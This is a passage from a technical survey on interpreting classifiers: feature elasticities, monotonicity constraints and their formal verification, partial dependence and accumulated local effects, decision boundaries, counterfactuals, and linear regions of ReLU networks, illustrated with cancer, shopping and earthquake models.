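| Patient | Size term's share of score | Size elasticity | Biomarker elasticity | Irregularity elasticity | Size log-gradient |
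|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-cancer | 58% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Mixed | 58% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 2.22 |
| Size-driven | 91% | 1.46 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 11.31 |
| Biomarker-driven | 20% | 0.33 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 1.95 |

The no-cancer and mixed patients have almost the same elasticities, but their log-gradients differ by a factor of four because the mixed patient's score is four times as high. A 1% larger tumour adds about 0.005 to the no-cancer patient's cancer score and 0.022 to the mixed patient's. Elasticities are convenient for comparing features within one score. Log-gradients are better for predictions, because subtracting them gives the effect on the margin, which does not depend on how one writes the scores.

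When all the coefficients are positive, a feature's elasticity never falls as that feature increases. Its rate of change with respect to log x_j is Σ w_k β_kj² − (Σ w_k β_kj)², where w_k is term k's share of the score. This is the variance of the exponents under those weights, so it cannot be negative. In the cancer model, the size term makes up a growing share of the score as the tumour grows, and the size elasticity rises from near 0 towards 1.6.

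### Summarising an effect that varies

A doctor needs a range of elasticities, because using a different value for every conceivable patient is impractical. When a signomial has positive coefficients, a feature's elasticity is a weighted average of its exponents, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. In the cancer score, irregularity has exponents of 0.8 and 0.4, so its elasticity is between 0.4 and 0.8 for every possible patient. For size, the range is 0 to 1.6, because size doesn't appear in the biomarker term and so has an exponent of 0 there.

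Restricting the region narrows the range of each elasticity. The ratio of the size term to the biomarker term is 1.4 · x₁^1.6 · x₂^(−1.8) · x₃^0.4, which rises with size and irregularity and falls with the biomarker. Among patients whose three measurements all lie between 1 and 3, the ratio is therefore lowest at (1, 3, 1) and highest at (3, 1, 3). The elasticities at these two points give ranges of 0.26 to 1.48 for size, 0.13 to 1.51 for the biomarker and 0.46 to 0.77 for irregularity. These ranges hold for every patient in the region, which a sample of patients could not have established.

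The sign of a feature's effect is often easier to determine than its range. If the product of the coefficient and the feature's exponent has the same sign in every term, increasing the feature moves the score in that direction at every input. In the margin of the cancer model, every product is positive or zero, because the no-cancer terms have negative exponents and are subtracted. A larger tumour therefore raises the probability of cancer for every possible patient, as do higher values of the other two measurements.

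If the products have different signs, the direction can depend on the input, as it does in the fraud model of Lumadjeng and colleagues. They interpret the first term, whose coefficient is −0.07, as a filter that lets the model flag cash-outs and transfers. The input that marks a transaction as a cash-out has an exponent of −0.14 in that term, so the product is positive. In the second term, the coefficient is 0.09 and the same input has an exponent of −0.06, so the product is negative. With all the other inputs equal to 1, increasing the cash-out input lowers the fraud score once the rescaled account balance exceeds about 1.5. The interpretation is correct for transfers, which appear only in the first term, but for cash-outs it holds only when the balance is low. The range rule also fails for this model, because a negative coefficient can make some of the weights in G1 negative.

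### Coefficients and shape functions

In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). One more unit of a feature with weight w adds w to the score and multiplies the odds by e^w, the odds ratio. A weight of 0.7 gives an odds ratio of about 2, whatever the values of the other features, but the change in probability depends on where it starts. Doubling the odds raises a patient's probability from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 95% to 97%.

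A feature with a large coefficient may matter little in practice because its value hardly varies. Lumadjeng and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the online shopping data, and its three largest coefficients belonged to the month, whether the visitor was returning, and visits to administrative pages. When they ranked the same model's features with SHAP, which for a linear model also takes into account how far each value is from the average, PageValues per ExitRate came first. They suggest that the month ranks so highly in the regression because the model cannot capture multiplicative interactions well. But the order changed within a single model, which suggests that the spread of the features explains the month's high rank at least as much.

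If an additive model has no interactions involving feature j, changing j from a to b changes the score by exactly f_j(b) − f_j(a), where f_j is the feature's curve, whatever the values of the other features. If the model has pairwise interactions involving j, the score change also includes the changes in those two-feature functions, which depend on the value of the partner feature.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) shows how such a curve can reveal an error in a model. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground that liquefies in an earthquake. Kumar trained an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose shape functions are step functions learned from boosted trees, on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The features are groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the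 nearest free face, such as a riverbank. The curve for shaking dips near 0.42 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so stronger shaking there lowers the model's estimate of the risk. An engineer can see immediately from the plot that this is wrong. Another group had earlier found such a dip and replaced it by hand with a rising curve, which lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

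Editing a curve by hand works less well when interactions matter, because the same mistake can also be present in a two-feature function, where it is harder to see. The problem grows as functions take more features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models with interactions of any order. Nobody can plot a function of five features, so the paper uses neural network verifiers, programs that calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the value of each neuron.

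### Steps in trees

Derivatives are useless for a decision tree. Its output is constant between thresholds, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds themselves. The effect of a feature is a step function, and the size of the steps depends on the branch. Kumar gives a small example with two trees whose outputs add up to a score:

| Tree | Condition | Output |
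|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groundwater above 2.5 m, shaking below 0.42 g | 0.3 |
| 1 | Groundwater above 2.5 m, shaking at least 0.42 g | 0.5 |
| 1 | Groundwater at 2.5 m or deeper, shaking below 0.42 g | −0.1 |
| 1 | Groundwater at 2.5 m or deeper, shaking at least 0.42 g | 0.05 |
| 2 | Less than 1 km from a free face | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 km or more from a free face | −0.3 |

Stronger shaking has no effect until it reaches 0.42 g. It then adds 0.2 to the score where the groundwater is shallow and 0.15 where it is deep. The effect of distance to the free face doesn't depend on the other features, because none of them shares its tree. This completely describes the two-tree model. Kumar's full model, built with the boosting program XGBoost, has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. It can also be described completely, but the description would be too long for a person to use.

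### Monotonicity

Often people do not need to know the whole effect, only that it never goes in the wrong direction. A function f is non-decreasing in feature j if raising x_j while holding the other features fixed never lowers the output:

x_j ≤ x_j′ implies f(x₁, …, x_j, …, x_m) ≤ f(x₁, …, x_j′, …, x_m), for all values of the other features

A classifier's output is non-decreasing in a feature if raising that feature, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output, and non-increasing if doing so never raises it. The output is monotone in the feature if either condition holds. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) give the example of a used car, whose estimated value should never rise with the distance driven. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), regulation imposes such conditions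 in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, argue that complex models are hard to interpret because their features interact. They argue that monotonicity helps because it lets people reason about the direction of one feature's effect without knowing the values of the other features. The features may still interact just as strongly, but the interactions can only change the size of the effect, not its direction.

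The direction of a feature's effect does not determine the level of the output, however. Kumar wanted a model that never predicts spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. An additive model constrained to be monotone in all four features still gave a 50.3% probability of spreading at a site that was very close to a free face and had groundwater at 5.003 metres. Deeper groundwater always lowered the model's estimate, but at this site it did not lower it enough to outweigh the other features.

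### Building monotonicity into a model

A linear model is non-decreasing in a feature exactly when the feature's weight is not negative. The condition is less simple when the model multiplies features together. Gupta and colleagues consider the function a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁x₂ for inputs between 0 and 1. Positive coefficients guarantee that it increases in both features, but it can also do so when a₃ is negative. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂ has a slope in x₁ of 1 − 0.5x₂, which is never below 0.5, and by symmetry the same is true of its slope in x₂.

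Their solution is to describe the same function by its values at the four corners of the square. This is the simplest case of a lattice, a table of outputs at regularly spaced inputs with interpolation in between. The function is non-decreasing in x₁ exactly when the value at each right-hand corner is at least the value at the corner to its left. The same comparison from bottom to top tests whether it is non-decreasing in x₂. Suppose the left-hand corners are 0 at the bottom and 0.4 at the top, and the right-hand corners are 1 and 0.4. The function is non-decreasing in x₁, since 1 ≥ 0 and 0.4 ≥ 0.4, but not in x₂, because it falls from 1 to 0.4 on the right. During training, these comparisons become linear constraints on the table entries. The drawback is that a table with two values per feature has 2^D entries for D features, or 65,536 for 16 features.

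A neural network is non-decreasing in all its inputs if its weights are never negative and its activation functions, which each layer applies to its weighted sums, never decrease. This holds because sums and compositions of non-decreasing functions are non-decreasing. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces this construction back to 1993. With ReLU, now the standard activation function, the construction can only produce convex functions, whose slope never falls, because ReLU is convex and non-negative weights preserve convexity. The network can therefore represent a risk that rises faster and faster, but not one that rises and then levels off.

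Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by making all the weights non-positive. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of layers restores it. Two successive layers with non-positive weights and a ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights and −ReLU(−x) between them. That function rises and then becomes flat, whereas ReLU is flat and then rises. Alternating between them lets the network curve both upward and downward, and Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function.

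Networks with constrained weights are hard to train, because a poor starting point can leave every unit on the flat part of its activation function, σ. Sartor and colleagues therefore also propose a layer with unrestricted weights, which applies the positive weights to σ(x) and the negative weights to σ(−x). Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a function that rises with x, as the positive terms do.

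*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) presents monotonic networks whose learned functions can all be plotted. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learned one-variable function on each connection, where an ordinary network has a weight. Each function is a spline, which is guaranteed to increase if its coefficients are in increasing order. The first coefficient is free, and each later one equals the previous coefficient plus the exponential of a free parameter. Because exponentials are always positive, the coefficients increase whatever values training produces. With two or more layers, the plots are not shape functions, because most of them show how one internal quantity affects another, and an input's effect on the output is a composition of many of the plotted functions.

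A network described as "monotone" may not be monotone in its original inputs. MonoNet guarantees monotonicity only from a chosen hidden layer to the output. The layers before it are unrestricted, so an original input can still affect the output in any way. Krasnov and colleagues prove that a network that turns inputs into internal features has a monotone replacement that groups a given dataset in the same way, with at most twice as many features. The proof uses the fact that any smooth function on a bounded region is the sum of an increasing and a decreasing function. If an unrestricted classifier then uses these features, its predictions need not be monotone in either the inputs or the features.

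### Proving or refuting monotonicity after training

Developers can also keep the model's structure unchanged and add a penalty during training whenever the output moves in the wrong direction at a sampled input. This is easy to do but does not guarantee monotonicity between the samples. Plots can also miss violations. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained a network with such a penalty on COMPAS data about the risk of reoffending, in which 4 of the 13 features were supposed to be monotone. They plotted the output against each of the four for one person, and no curve showed a violation. Yet an altered record with no higher value on any of the four features, and the same values on the rest, received a higher score. If the four features are changed one at a time, at least one step must raise the score, but the plots did not cover the line on which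 that step lies.

For a differentiable function, monotonicity in x_j means that the slope in x_j is never negative, so Liu and colleagues search for the smallest slope in the input region. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope depends only on which hidden units are active. Take f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Its slope is 0 below zero, 2 between 0 and 1, and 1 above that, so f is non-decreasing. If only the second unit were active, the slope would be −1, but this cannot happen because any x above 1 is also above 0. The method gives each unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, and adds inequalities that exclude impossible combinations. This makes the search a mixed integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem for which good software exists.

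If the minimum is at least zero, the network is monotone. The software can also stop early and report a lower bound on the minimum, which proves monotonicity if it is not negative. Exact solutions become impractical at around a thousand units. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check two layers at a time. This can prove monotonicity but not refute it, because a network can be monotone even if some of its parts are not.

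No method for checking monotonicity is likely to be fast for every network. Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established in a more general setting. The proof converts any logical formula into a network g with outputs between 0 and 1, where g is positive for some input if the formula can be true and zero for every input otherwise. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(g − t). If g is always zero, so is the result, which is therefore non-decreasing in t. If g is positive somewhere, the result falls there as t increases from 0. A fast test for monotonicity would therefore reveal whether any given formula can be true, which is an NP-hard problem. For networks with sigmoid activations, Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a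 polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. He concludes that it is reasonable to build monotonicity into the network or repair violations during training.

These results concern the worst case, and particular models can be much easier to verify. To verify a tree ensemble, Kumar writes every tree as nested if-then-else statements and passes their sum to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. Here the conditions are that two sites differ only in shaking and that the one with stronger shaking has the lower score. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver found within a second that raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g could lower the score by 0.15.

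A version trained with monotone constraints passed the test, but the direct proof took 480 seconds. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds, and this is valid because a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing. However, a fall in one tree does not prove that the whole model is non-monotone, since rises in other trees may offset it. Kumar judges the unconstrained additive model to be non-monotone because its shape function for shaking has 272 falling segments. That is not a proof for a model with interactions, because the two-feature functions could offset every fall. The conclusion is still right, because Kumar also increased the shaking step by step at sampled sites, and the estimated risk fell somewhere along 116 of the 120 resulting curves for models of this kind.

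A more readable model can take longer to verify. Another of Kumar's conditions was that the model should never predict spreading at a site that is more than 2.5 km from a free face and has shaking below 0.35 g. The solver refuted this within a second for the unconstrained XGBoost model but needed 1,331 seconds for the additive model, whose six two-feature functions expand to about 23,400 if-then-else statements. The proofs apply only within the limits Kumar set, which roughly match the range of the data, so they would not cover a future earthquake with stronger shaking than any in the dataset.

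### Averages for models without a usable formula

When a model is too complex for any of this, or its owner lets people submit inputs but not see inside, one can still vary a feature and watch the output. Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, sets feature j to a value v in every recorded input, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs:

PD_j(v) = (1/n) · Σ_i f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

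Here x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for all the features of the i-th input except feature j. For an additive model without interactions, the result is the shape function plus a constant, provided f is the score and not the probability.

The average can mislead when features are correlated, because it then includes combinations that never occur. Suppose a clinic has three patients, whose tumour size and biomarker level are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A model computes the score x₁ + x₂, except that it gives 10 whenever the two measurements differ by 2. No patient is near those combinations, so the data would not have corrected the error.

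| Tumour size | Score at biomarker 1 | Score at biomarker 2 | Score at biomarker 3 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2** | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | **6** | 7 |

The bold scores belong to the real patients. Partial dependence falls from 5 to 4 and then jumps to 7, which suggests that a medium-sized tumour is safest. The dip comes entirely from the two imaginary patients with a score of 10.

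Accumulated local effects, a method by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, avoid this by making only small changes to real inputs. The method divides the range of feature j into intervals. For each input whose value lies in an interval, it moves feature j from the lower end of the interval to the upper end and records the change in the output. It averages these changes within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean over the data is zero. As the intervals become narrower, the curve approaches

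ALE_j(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = u] du − constant

where the integral runs from the smallest value of the feature up to v, and E[… | x_j = u] is the average over inputs whose feature j equals u.

In the clinic, the interval from 1 to 2 contains the patients (1, 1) and (2, 2). Moving the tumour size from 1 to 2 raises the first patient's score from 2 to 3 and the second's from 3 to 4. The interval from 2 to 3 contains the remaining patient, whose score rises from 5 to 6 as the size moves from 2 to 3. The accumulated effects at sizes 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 1 and 2, or −1, 0 and 1 after centring. They rise steadily, as the model's scores do for patients like the real ones.

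Accumulated local effects can mislead in a different way. If the score is x₁ · x₂ and the patients are the same, the average changes are 1.5 in the lower interval and 3 in the upper one, so the curve bends upwards even though each patient's score is a straight line in tumour size. This happens because patients with larger tumours also have higher biomarker levels, and each interval averages over different patients. Partial dependence gives a straight line through 2, 4 and 6, which is closer to what happens when one patient's tumour grows and the biomarker stays the same.

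Both methods also hide opposite effects that cancel out when averaged. Take the score (x₁ − 2) · (x₂ − 2), and suppose that all nine combinations of the values 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. Both curves for tumour size are flat, although a larger tumour raises the score of every patient with a biomarker level of 3 and lowers it for every patient with a level of 1. Drawing a separate curve for each patient would reveal this. Because averaging can hide opposite effects, an average curve that always rises does not show that the model is monotone.

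## Finding the decision boundary and the changes that cross it

A patient or a customer usually sees only the label, which changes at the decision boundary. With two classes, the boundary is where the margin is zero. With more classes, the boundary between two of them consists of the inputs where their scores are equal and no other score is higher, because a tie for second place does not affect the prediction. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also works for classifiers without scores, in which an input lies on the boundary between two classes if an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other.

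### The shape of the boundary in each family

In this table, t is the score at which the label changes. It is 0 for a sigmoid model with a probability threshold of 0.5.

| Family | Where the boundary lies | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ = t | A hyperplane, which is flat |
| Additive model | b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ) = t | A curved surface, possibly in several pieces |
| Signomial score with one term | β₁ log x₁ + … + βₘ log xₘ = log(t/α) | A hyperplane in the logarithms of the features |
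| Signomial score or margin with several terms | Sum of the terms = t | A curved surface |
| Decision tree | Between leaves with different labels | Walls of boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes |
| Nearest neighbour | Equally far from two training examples with different labels | Flat pieces |
| ReLU network | A different linear equation in each region of the input space | Flat pieces that join at the edges of the regions |

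An additive model can have a closed boundary. For example, the score x₁² + x₂² − 1 has two parabolas as shape functions, and its boundary at the threshold t = 0 is a circle. Because the model has no interactions, the plot of a single shape function is enough to find where a change in that feature crosses the boundary. If the current score is z, the crossing is where the curve reaches its current height plus t − z. If the curve never reaches that height, no value of the feature can change the label.

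A tree ensemble cuts the input space at every threshold in every tree, and its score is constant within each of the resulting boxes. Four features with 100 thresholds each give 101⁴ boxes, or about 104 million. The decision boundary is made up of flat faces of these boxes, too many for anyone to read as a list.

Each piece of a nearest-neighbour classifier's decision boundary consists of points equally far from two training examples a and b with different labels, so its points satisfy ‖x − a‖² = ‖x − b‖². The ‖x‖² terms cancel, leaving the linear equation 2(b − a)·x = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖², which makes the piece flat. If a healthy patient has a tumour size of 1 and a cancer patient has a size of 3, with everything else equal, the boundary is at 2. Adding a healthy patient with a size of 2.6 to the training data moves the boundary to 2.8. With k neighbours the pieces are still flat, because the set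 of the k nearest examples changes only where two examples are equally far away.

### The boundary of the shopping model

The shopping model of Lumadjeng and colleagues has a single score with one term:

z = 0.10 · PVER^1.09 · ShopIntensity^0.66 · PageValues^0.47 · Month^0.07 · IsReturn^(−0.04) · Administrative^(−0.14) · ExitRates^(−0.41)

PVER stands for PageValues per ExitRate, Administrative counts the administrative pages visited, and every input is a rescaled value between 1 and 10. The probability threshold for predicting a purchase, 0.559, corresponds to a score of log(0.559/0.441) = 0.237. Dividing by 0.10 and taking logarithms gives the boundary:

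1.09 log PVER + 0.66 log ShopIntensity + 0.47 log PageValues + 0.07 log Month − 0.04 log IsReturn − 0.14 log Administrative − 0.41 log ExitRates = 0.863

This boundary is a hyperplane in the seven logarithms but curved in the features themselves. To cross it by changing one input with exponent β, one has to multiply that input by (0.237/z)^(1/β), where z is the current score. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe a session with a purchase probability of 0.555, just below the threshold. By the printed formula, its score is 0.221, so the score has to rise by 7.3%. A 6.7% increase in PVER alone would be enough, as would an 11% increase in ShopIntensity, a 16% increase in PageValues or a 16% decrease in ExitRates. These figures treat the inputs as independent, although three of them contain PageValues.

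Every factor in the formula is positive, so the score is positive and its sigmoid is always above 0.5. The lowest possible score, 0.026, gives a purchase probability of 0.506. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore label every session a purchase, although only 15.5% of the sessions in the data ended in one. The model's probabilities can rank sessions, but they are not estimates of how often people buy.

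The printed formula also conflicts with an example in the appendix, where a session has a probability of 0.450, which would require a score of −0.20. The listed contributions include a baseline of −0.82, +0.42 from PVER and +0.18 from ShopIntensity, which add up to −0.22. These look like amounts on the logarithmic scale, so the example may apply the sigmoid to log z instead of z, or the trained model may contain a constant that the printed formula omits. In both cases the boundary would still be flat in the logarithms, but in a different place.

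### How features move the margin and the probabilities

Property D1 describes how quickly a feature moves an input towards or away from the boundary. G_c,j is again the log-gradient for class c and feature j. Since the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives,

∂(z_c − z_c′)/∂log x_j = G_c,j − G_c′,j

In the cancer model, the margin's sensitivity to tumour size is 1.6 times the size term of the cancer score plus 1.2 times the size term of the no-cancer score. The second part is added because the margin subtracts the no-cancer score, in which size has a negative exponent.

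D2 gives the effect on a probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log p_c = z_c − log Σ_r exp(z_r). The derivative of the last term is the average of the log-gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Multiplying by p_c turns the derivative of log p_c into the derivative of p_c:

∂p_c/∂log x_j = p_c · (G_c,j − Σ_r p_r G_r,j)

With two classes this becomes p₁(1 − p₁) times the margin sensitivity. The four patients have these values:

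| Patient | Margin | Margin sensitivity to size | Margin sensitivity to biomarker | Probability sensitivity to size | Probability sensitivity to biomarker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-cancer | −1.95 | 2.21 | 2.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mixed | +1.56 | 2.79 | 2.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Size-driven | +7.13 | 11.48 | 1.87 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Biomarker-driven | +5.37 | 2.58 | 8.71 | 0.012 | 0.040 |

These margins again come from the printed formulas, so the mixed patient counts as a cancer case. Among the patients, the size-driven patient's margin is the most sensitive to tumour size, but their probability is the least sensitive to it. The model gives this patient's predicted class a probability of 99.9%, so even a large change in the margin hardly affects the probability.

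With three or more classes, D1 and D2 can differ in sign, as in the birthweight example. If classes A, B and C have log-gradients of 6, 2 and 1 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, raising the feature increases B's margin over C. But B's probability falls, because its log-gradient of 2 is below the probability-weighted average of 3.7.

### Finding where a change crosses the boundary

How much larger would the no-cancer patient's tumour have to be for the label to change? By property G2, multiplying the size by q multiplies each term by a known power of q. The label changes where the two scores are equal:

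0.331 · q^1.6 + 0.241 = 1.403 · q^(−1.2) + 1.120

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but trial and error quickly gives a numerical one. At q = 2.40 the left side is 1.584 and the right side is 1.611, and at q = 2.45 they are 1.629 and 1.599. The two sides are equal at about q = 2.42, which corresponds to a tumour size of 1.70. The biomarker alone would have to rise by a factor of 2.60, and irregularity alone by a factor of 3.6. If all three measurements rose together, an increase of 43% in each would be enough.

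The margin rises steadily with tumour size, so there is only one crossing. Other signomials can cross the boundary several times as one feature grows. Descartes' rule of signs, which also holds for real exponents, limits the number of crossings to the number of times the coefficients change sign when the margin's terms are ordered by their exponent in that feature. Two classes with three terms each can therefore have at most five crossings.

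One might hope to skip this calculation and use D1, dividing the margin by its sensitivity to get the required change in log x₁. The results are uneven:

| Patient | Present tumour size | Crossing estimated from D1 | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-cancer | 0.7 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| Mixed | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Size-driven | 3.0 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Biomarker-driven | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The first estimate is nearly perfect only because its errors happen to cancel. On the way to the boundary, the sensitivity falls from 2.21 to 2.03 and then rises to 2.77. For the size-driven patient, the sensitivity of 11.48 applies only to very large tumours. At a size of 1.61, where the estimate places the boundary, the model still gives a 93% probability of cancer. D1 gives the exact slope at one point, but the boundary may be far from that point.

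### Distance to the boundary and nearest counterfactuals

The distance from an input to the boundary is the length of the shortest change that reaches it. In a linear model, the score changes fastest in the direction of the weights w. Moving a distance s in that direction changes the score by s · ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so

distance = |z − t| / ‖w‖

With t = 0, a score of 2 means a distance of 0.4 if the weights are 3 and 4, and a distance of 4 if they are 0.3 and 0.4.

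Passing a score through an invertible function, for instance doubling it, leaves every surface of equal score in place. The gradient keeps or reverses its direction, but its length can change. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, uses this to look for a short, readable formula for a network's boundary, by matching the directions of the formula's gradients to those of the network's and ignoring their lengths. If the directions match everywhere, the boundary is a surface on which the formula has a constant value.

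For a curved boundary, dividing the margin by the length of the margin's gradient only estimates the distance to the boundary. For the no-cancer patient, the estimate is 0.40, but a numerical search finds the nearest boundary point at about (1.05, 1.01, 1.05), which is 0.53 away. An input just beyond that point is a nearest counterfactual, the closest input with a different class.

How close a counterfactual is depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean distance combines changes in tumour size and biomarker level as if they had the same units, so recording size in millimetres instead of centimetres would change which counterfactual is nearest. It also tends to spread the change over many features. For a linear model, minimising the sum of the absolute changes instead gives a counterfactual that changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

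*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* analyses a third measure, the number of features that change. Under this measure, the no-cancer patient has infinitely many nearest counterfactuals, because any tumour size above 1.70 changes the label by itself, as does any biomarker level above 1.82 or any irregularity above 2.88. A complete answer has to cover all of them, which takes only three intervals here. According to the paper, however, listing every nearest counterfactual takes a lot of computation in general, and may be infeasible when there are infinitely many and no compact set of intervals describes them.

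A single counterfactual also doesn't guarantee anything about similar inputs. Suppose a lender tells a loan applicant that an income of 40,000 would have been enough. If the model is not monotone, it might still reject the applicant at 41,000. This can't happen in the cancer model because it is monotone. If it classifies one patient as having cancer, it gives the same classification to any patient whose three measurements are all at least as high.

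Families differ in what it takes to find a nearest counterfactual:

- A linear model needs only the formula.
- For a decision tree, one can go through the leaves with a different label and move each feature just far enough to enter the leaf's box. If a tree predicts cancer when size and biomarker are both above 2, a patient at (1, 1.5) has to move to just beyond (2, 2), a distance of 1.12.
- Smooth models allow a search that follows gradients, but such a search can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest.
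- Tree ensembles and ReLU networks need an optimisation solver to prove that nothing is closer.
- If people can only submit inputs and see labels, every counterfactual they find shows that the distance is at most a certain amount. It does not rule out a closer one.

Even the true nearest counterfactual may describe an input that could not exist. For the shopping session with a probability of 0.555, the shortest change in the logarithms raises the PVER input by 3.9% and PageValues by 1.6%, and lowers ExitRates by 1.4%. It also lowers the input for returning visitors by 0.1%, although that input has only two possible values. Realistic advice requires added constraints, for example that age cannot fall, that whole numbers stay whole, or that features built from other features are recomputed. Each constraint leaves fewer candidates, so the nearest one is at least as far away as before.

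### Linear regions of ReLU networks

As long as no unit in a ReLU network switches between active (passing on its sum) and inactive (giving zero), the whole network is a linear function. A linear region is a connected part of the input space where this is so. Take a network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1), and the score z = h₁ + h₂ − 1, which predicts cancer when z is positive:

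| Active units | Region | Score | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | −1 | None |
| h₁ | x₁ > 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − 2 | x₁ = 2 |
| h₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ > 1 | x₂ − 2 | x₂ = 2 |
| Both | x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 3 | x₁ + x₂ = 3 |

The boundary goes straight up to (2, 1), diagonally to (1, 2) and then straight left. Both features matter at (0.5, 0.5), where the boundary is only 1.41 away, even though the score has zero slope in both. At (1.2, 0.95), the linear formula for the region gives a distance of 0.80, but the diagonal piece in the next region is only 0.60 away. The distance formula for linear models is reliable within a region only if no other region contains a closer piece of the boundary.

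Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, give an algorithm that finds every region of a trained network. It starts from an activation pattern, which labels every unit "active" or "inactive". For the first layer, each label corresponds to a linear inequality in the inputs. Once the first layer's labels are fixed, its outputs are linear in the inputs, so the second layer's labels also correspond to linear inequalities, and the same holds for each later layer. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities. Adding the equation z = t gives the piece of the boundary inside the region, if there is one.

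Many patterns describe no region because their inequalities contradict each other. Joyce and Verschelde search the patterns as a tree instead of testing each one separately. A network with six layers of five units has 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, but they found an average of only 118 regions in 50 such networks with random weights. Adding skip connections, which feed the output of one layer into a later one as well as the next, raised the average to 207.

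The number of regions still becomes too large for bigger networks. The known upper bounds grow with the product of the layer widths, each raised to the power of the number of inputs (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026, *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*). With 13 inputs, doubling the width of one layer multiplies the bound by 2¹³, or 8,192. Real networks usually have far fewer regions than the bounds allow, but they can have too many for one region to be informative about the next input.

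Joyce and Verschelde measured this by counting how many of 10,000 test images fell in a region that also contained a training image. In small networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, the average was 3,201 for images of handwritten digits and 7 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nearly every test photograph therefore had a linear formula that applied to none of the training images. These networks classified only 39% of the photographs correctly.

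### Space explanations

One can also look for a large area in which the label provably stays the same, without listing every region. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) defines a space explanation of class c as a logical formula such that every input satisfying it receives class c. In the small network above, "x₁ ≤ 1.8, x₂ ≤ 1.8 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.5" is a space explanation of "no cancer". The last condition relates the two features, whereas earlier methods gave each feature a separate interval. Separate intervals form a box, which fits a diagonal boundary badly.

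The method starts with two contradictory statements. Statement A is that the input equals a particular patient's record. Statement B is that the input is in the permitted range and the network does not assign it this patient's class. A solver proves the contradiction, and a technique called Craig interpolation extracts from the proof a formula that follows from A and still contradicts B. This formula is usually much less specific than the patient's record, but the network still assigns the patient's class to every permitted input that satisfies it.

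Labbaf and colleagues tested five versions of interpolation on three networks. An intermediate version gave these averages per input:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Inequalities | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 units | 51 | 0.04 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 units | 46 | 0.34 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 units | 209 | 10.25 s |

The version that produces the most specific formulas was useless because it returned only the original input. The formulas for the digits, by contrast, had about 67,000 inequalities on average, and even 51 are too many to read. Removing every redundant condition cut the heart formulas to about five inequalities and took 12 seconds per formula. On the other two networks, this step did not finish within the two hours allowed for each dataset. Run times grew slowly with the number of inputs and much faster as the number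 of hidden layers rose from one to four. Labbaf and colleagues suspect this is because their solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

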